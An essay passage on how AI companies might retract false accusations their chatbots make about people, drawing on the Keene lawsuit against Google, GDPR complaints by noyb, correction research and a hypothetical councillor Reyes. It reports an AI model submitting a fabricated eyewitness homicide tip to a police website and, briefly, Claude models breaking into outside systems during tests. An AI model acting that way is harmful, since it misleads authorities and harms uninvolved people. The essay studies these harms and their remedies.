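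Researchers can edit a model by finding the numbers inside it that link a name to a fact and adjusting them to make a different answer more likely. This works best when there is a correct answer to put in. An engineer who edits out "Reyes took money from a builder" has to replace it with something, and "Reyes never took money" would be just as unfounded.

Edits can also be incomplete. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen and colleagues, 2023) found that editing one fact in a model often left related facts unchanged. A model edited to stop producing a direct accusation against Reyes might still list Reyes among councillors suspected of corruption. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), Patil, Hase and Bansal attacked edited models and recovered supposedly deleted facts 38% of the time. Both studies used models that are now old.

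Retraining a model without the forum post would be more thorough, but it is far too slow and expensive for each complaint. The new model could still invent a similar accusation, as ChatGPT did about Lemley. And if the company has released a model for anyone to download, it can't correct the copies on other people's computers.

A list of corrections is probably the most practical fix. The company would keep an entry about Reyes, and its software would add it to the model's input whenever a user asked about Reyes. A separate program could compare each draft answer with the entry before the user saw it. Thelwall's results on retracted articles suggest that a correction works better in the model's input than in its training text, but it won't work every time.

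Even a small failure rate matters when many people ask. If a patched assistant repeats the accusation in 1 of every 200 answers and 10,000 people ask about Reyes, about 50 of them will still receive it. The company could easily miss this in testing. If it asks 100 test questions, the chance that no answer repeats the accusation is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. It would need about 600 questions to bring that chance down to 5%, and they would have to resemble the questions voters ask.

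But none of these fixes reaches the people who asked before the patch, and they may be a bigger problem. If 2,000 voters had already asked and half had read the accusation as fact, that is 1,000 people, 20 times as many as the patch would later miss.

### Keene's complaints to Google

A lawsuit in Chicago may show what American law requires of a company after someone reports an error. The plaintiff, James Keene, is an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative and who inspired the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) quotes his complaint, which alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews said Keene "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". Google allegedly added later that the sentence was for murdering three women. Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such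 claim.

If the allegation is true, the attribution made matters worse by giving an invented claim the authority of a source that few readers would open. The usual remedy of asking the source for a correction would also have been useless, since Wikipedia's editors had nothing to fix.

Keene says he reported the errors twice in late May 2025 and again after another false statement on June 27, and that Google apologized privately for an unknown error by its AI. That November, Google's motion to dismiss was still pending and the two sides expected a trial to last about a week, according to *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's.

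In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. According to Bot Mutiny, Google argued that its overviews were starting points for research, not statements of fact, and pointed to a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes". The judge found that the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, meaning someone who is public only in connection with one subject, so Keene must prove actual malice.

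Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, alleging that the false statements had continued. According to the complaint, an overview on June 15, 2026, again stated that Keene was serving a life sentence, this time in Butner, North Carolina. Overviews also allegedly called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" on July 8 and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" on September 27. Keene has not proved any of this, and Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

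The alleged statement from June is the most damaging to Google, because it repeats an error that Keene had reported a year earlier. The later ones are harder to assess, because Google could have fixed the error about the life sentence and still published the separate claims, which Keene also denies, that he sold guns and was a kingpin. Any retraction duty needs a definition of "the same claim". A definition that covers only one sentence would let a company fix that sentence and leave every paraphrase in place, while one that covers anything bad about Keene would make the company responsible, after a single complaint, for errors it has never heard of. A reasonable middle course is to cover every wording of the same alleged act, so that "jailed for life" and "serving a life sentence in Butner" count as one claim.

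Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* describes a similar duty. It argues that an American court could find a knowing or reckless falsehood if a company learns that its software regularly makes a specific false statement and doesn't take "prompt and reasonable steps" to stop it. Adams let Starbuck's case continue partly because of letters giving this kind of notice. Under that test, a company would have a good defence if it had reduced the error to 1 answer in 200, but not if it had only apologized.

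### A right to accurate data in Europe

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to correct errors without undue delay when people demand it. These duties don't depend on actual malice. The Vienna privacy group noyb has used the regulation against OpenAI.

In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it by blocking all answers about the person. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The same answer correctly gave his home town and number of children. By then ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that the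 false data might still be inside the model.

Regulators have been far too slow for a councillor facing an election. Austria passed noyb's first complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European office. In March 2025, 11 months after noyb filed the complaint, the Irish regulator told TechCrunch it was still handling the case.

Regulators also disagree about what a company has to correct. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people can demand corrections to a system's answers but not to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said later that year that this depends on the model. Hamburg's view is more practical for Reyes, because voters see only the answers. But a company that fixes only the answers has to keep checking that the fix still works.

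The GDPR is less useful when nobody can disprove the claim. Two people linked to a group of investment companies asked Google to remove critical articles from its search results, and Google refused because it couldn't tell whether the articles were accurate. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google had to remove a result if the person showed that the information was manifestly inaccurate, but didn't have to investigate for itself. If Google learned that a court or regulator was considering the dispute, it had to add a warning to the results.

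Reyes probably couldn't show that the accusation is manifestly inaccurate. But the GDPR also lets people add a statement to incomplete data, and restrict the use of disputed data while the organization checks it. Both suit an accusation that nobody can settle, because Reyes can add a denial without proving it. These rights have to be balanced against free expression, so Reyes couldn't necessarily use them to stop voters from hearing about the post.

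The GDPR requires an organization that corrects personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It isn't clear that this rule covers ordinary chatbot users, and an AI company would surely argue that finding them all would take disproportionate effort.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A company can't tell anyone about a false statement until it discovers that its system made one, which can take a long time even when there is only one recipient. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a website run for the Philadelphia police.

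The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the incident under sensitive forms that Claude shouldn't have submitted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes what the model wrote, including "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the website had given no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't prohibited submitting forms.

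The model made up this tip rather than relaying someone's claim, but the police would have had trouble telling the difference. It wrote as if it were a witness and left the name and contact fields empty, so a detective who took the tip seriously would have had nobody to call.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the tip among the spam in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, built tools that blocked the known cases in testing, and said it was changing its training. It judged that Claude had been producing example content and not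 trying to mislead anyone. It said that this and the other cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact".

That is a fair description of the outcome, but the outcome depended largely on a spam filter. Once Anthropic knew about the tip, taking it back was simple, because there was one recipient and the police had kept a copy. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came before Anthropic knew. A company whose assistant had accused Reyes in private chats would have even more trouble detecting the accusations, because Reyes, who has the most reason to complain, can't see those chats.

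Companies can search their records on a huge scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, after Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those for similar incidents. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the incidents. Finding answers that mention both Reyes and a builder would be much easier, but it would mean searching customers' conversations.

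### What a correction can do for a reader

Telling past users is worthwhile only if a late correction changes what they believe, and psychologists have found that it does so only partly. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did this less when the correction included another explanation, such as arson.

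*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 such studies, covering more than 6,500 people. On average, only a small part of the false claim's influence remained after a correction. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, and worse after a delay or when people had seen the claim repeatedly. An AI company should therefore correct its assistant's error quickly and through the assistant.

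Political accusations may have a more lasting effect. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Thorson found that a false accusation against a candidate still lowered people's opinion of the candidate even after they read and accepted a correction. These readers got the correction almost at once, so Reyes might expect a worse result from a correction a month later. In *Correcting Erroneous Inferences in Memory* (2013), Guillory and Geraci used a story that led people to think a politician had taken a bribe. People relied less on the story after a trustworthy person corrected it, but the corrector's expertise alone made little difference.

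These experiments mostly tested corrections that told people a claim was false. A company usually couldn't say that the accusation against Reyes was false, only that the evidence was much weaker than its assistant had suggested. It also couldn't offer another explanation to replace the accusation. Such a notice would probably help less than a clear denial, but it should still help.

### Who keeps a list of what voters asked?

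To notify the 1,000 voters, the company needs a record of who read what. The same record would show which residents had asked whether their councillor took a bribe, and some of those residents might work for the council or the builder.

Once a company has such records, other people can demand them. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including chats users had deleted, and the requirement lasted until that September. If Reyes sued an AI company, Reyes's lawyers might ask for the names of everyone who had raised the accusation. Keeping records would make a correction more complete, but it would have a serious drawback if voters who feared being named stopped asking about their councillors at all, as they might.

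The company doesn't need a new list for most users, because many assistants already save past chats. It can attach a correction to the old chat and show it when the user next opens the app. It could also give each accusation a code when the assistant writes the answer, then search for that code later instead of having a program read everyone's conversations. The codes would need protection too, since they reveal what the user asked about, but they add little to what the saved chat already contains.

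People who delete their chats or turn off saving would never get the notice. That is acceptable because they chose not to leave a record, and Reyes's interest in correcting a few more voters doesn't justify keeping one against their wishes.

Notices can also hurt Reyes by reminding voters of an accusation they had forgotten. And a user who gets a notice every week will soon ignore them all. So a company should send them only when its assistant has made a serious error about a living person or when important new evidence has appeared.

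### Taking back the accusation against Reyes

Suppose an assistant has told 1,000 voters as a fact that Reyes took money from a builder, and Reyes complains. The company can't find out whether the accusation is true, but it can confirm its own error in minutes by comparing the answer with the single anonymous post that the assistant presented as fact. A duty to retract is therefore workable even for an unverifiable claim, because the company can withdraw its assertion that the accusation is a fact without taking a position on whether Reyes took the money.

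It should stop the flat assertion within days, by adding an entry to its list of corrections. The three weeks that California gives newspapers would be a reasonable limit for everything else. In that time, the company should test several hundred differently worded questions, clear the accusation from any notes its assistant has stored, and tell Reyes what it found. It should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. Voters with saved chats would see a notice such as this:

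> An earlier answer in this chat wrongly presented an accusation against Dana Reyes as fact, relying on one anonymous post. A search of public records found nothing that confirms or refutes the accusation, which Reyes denies.

If the assistant had instead given the careful answer, naming the post and describing its fruitless search, the company would have no error to take back. The company should add Reyes's denial to future answers, but it needn't notify people who already know how weak the evidence is.

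That changes if the poster admits inventing the story. The careful answer said that nothing refuted the accusation, but the admission does. The company should notify everyone it can reach, including the voters who got the careful answer, and its assistant should stop mentioning the accusation unless a user asks about it. If a council inquiry ends without a finding, updating future answers is probably enough.

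Reyes might never complain, so the company should also recheck the source of any accusation its assistant has repeated often. If the post has disappeared or the poster has edited it, the company has a reason to review the accusation.

A court or regulator should judge the company by the steps it took. Even after a careful repair, the assistant may still repeat the accusation to about 50 of the next 10,000 voters. A rule that punished every such answer would push companies back to blocking Reyes's name. But if Reyes sends the company one of those answers, it has to reopen the case.
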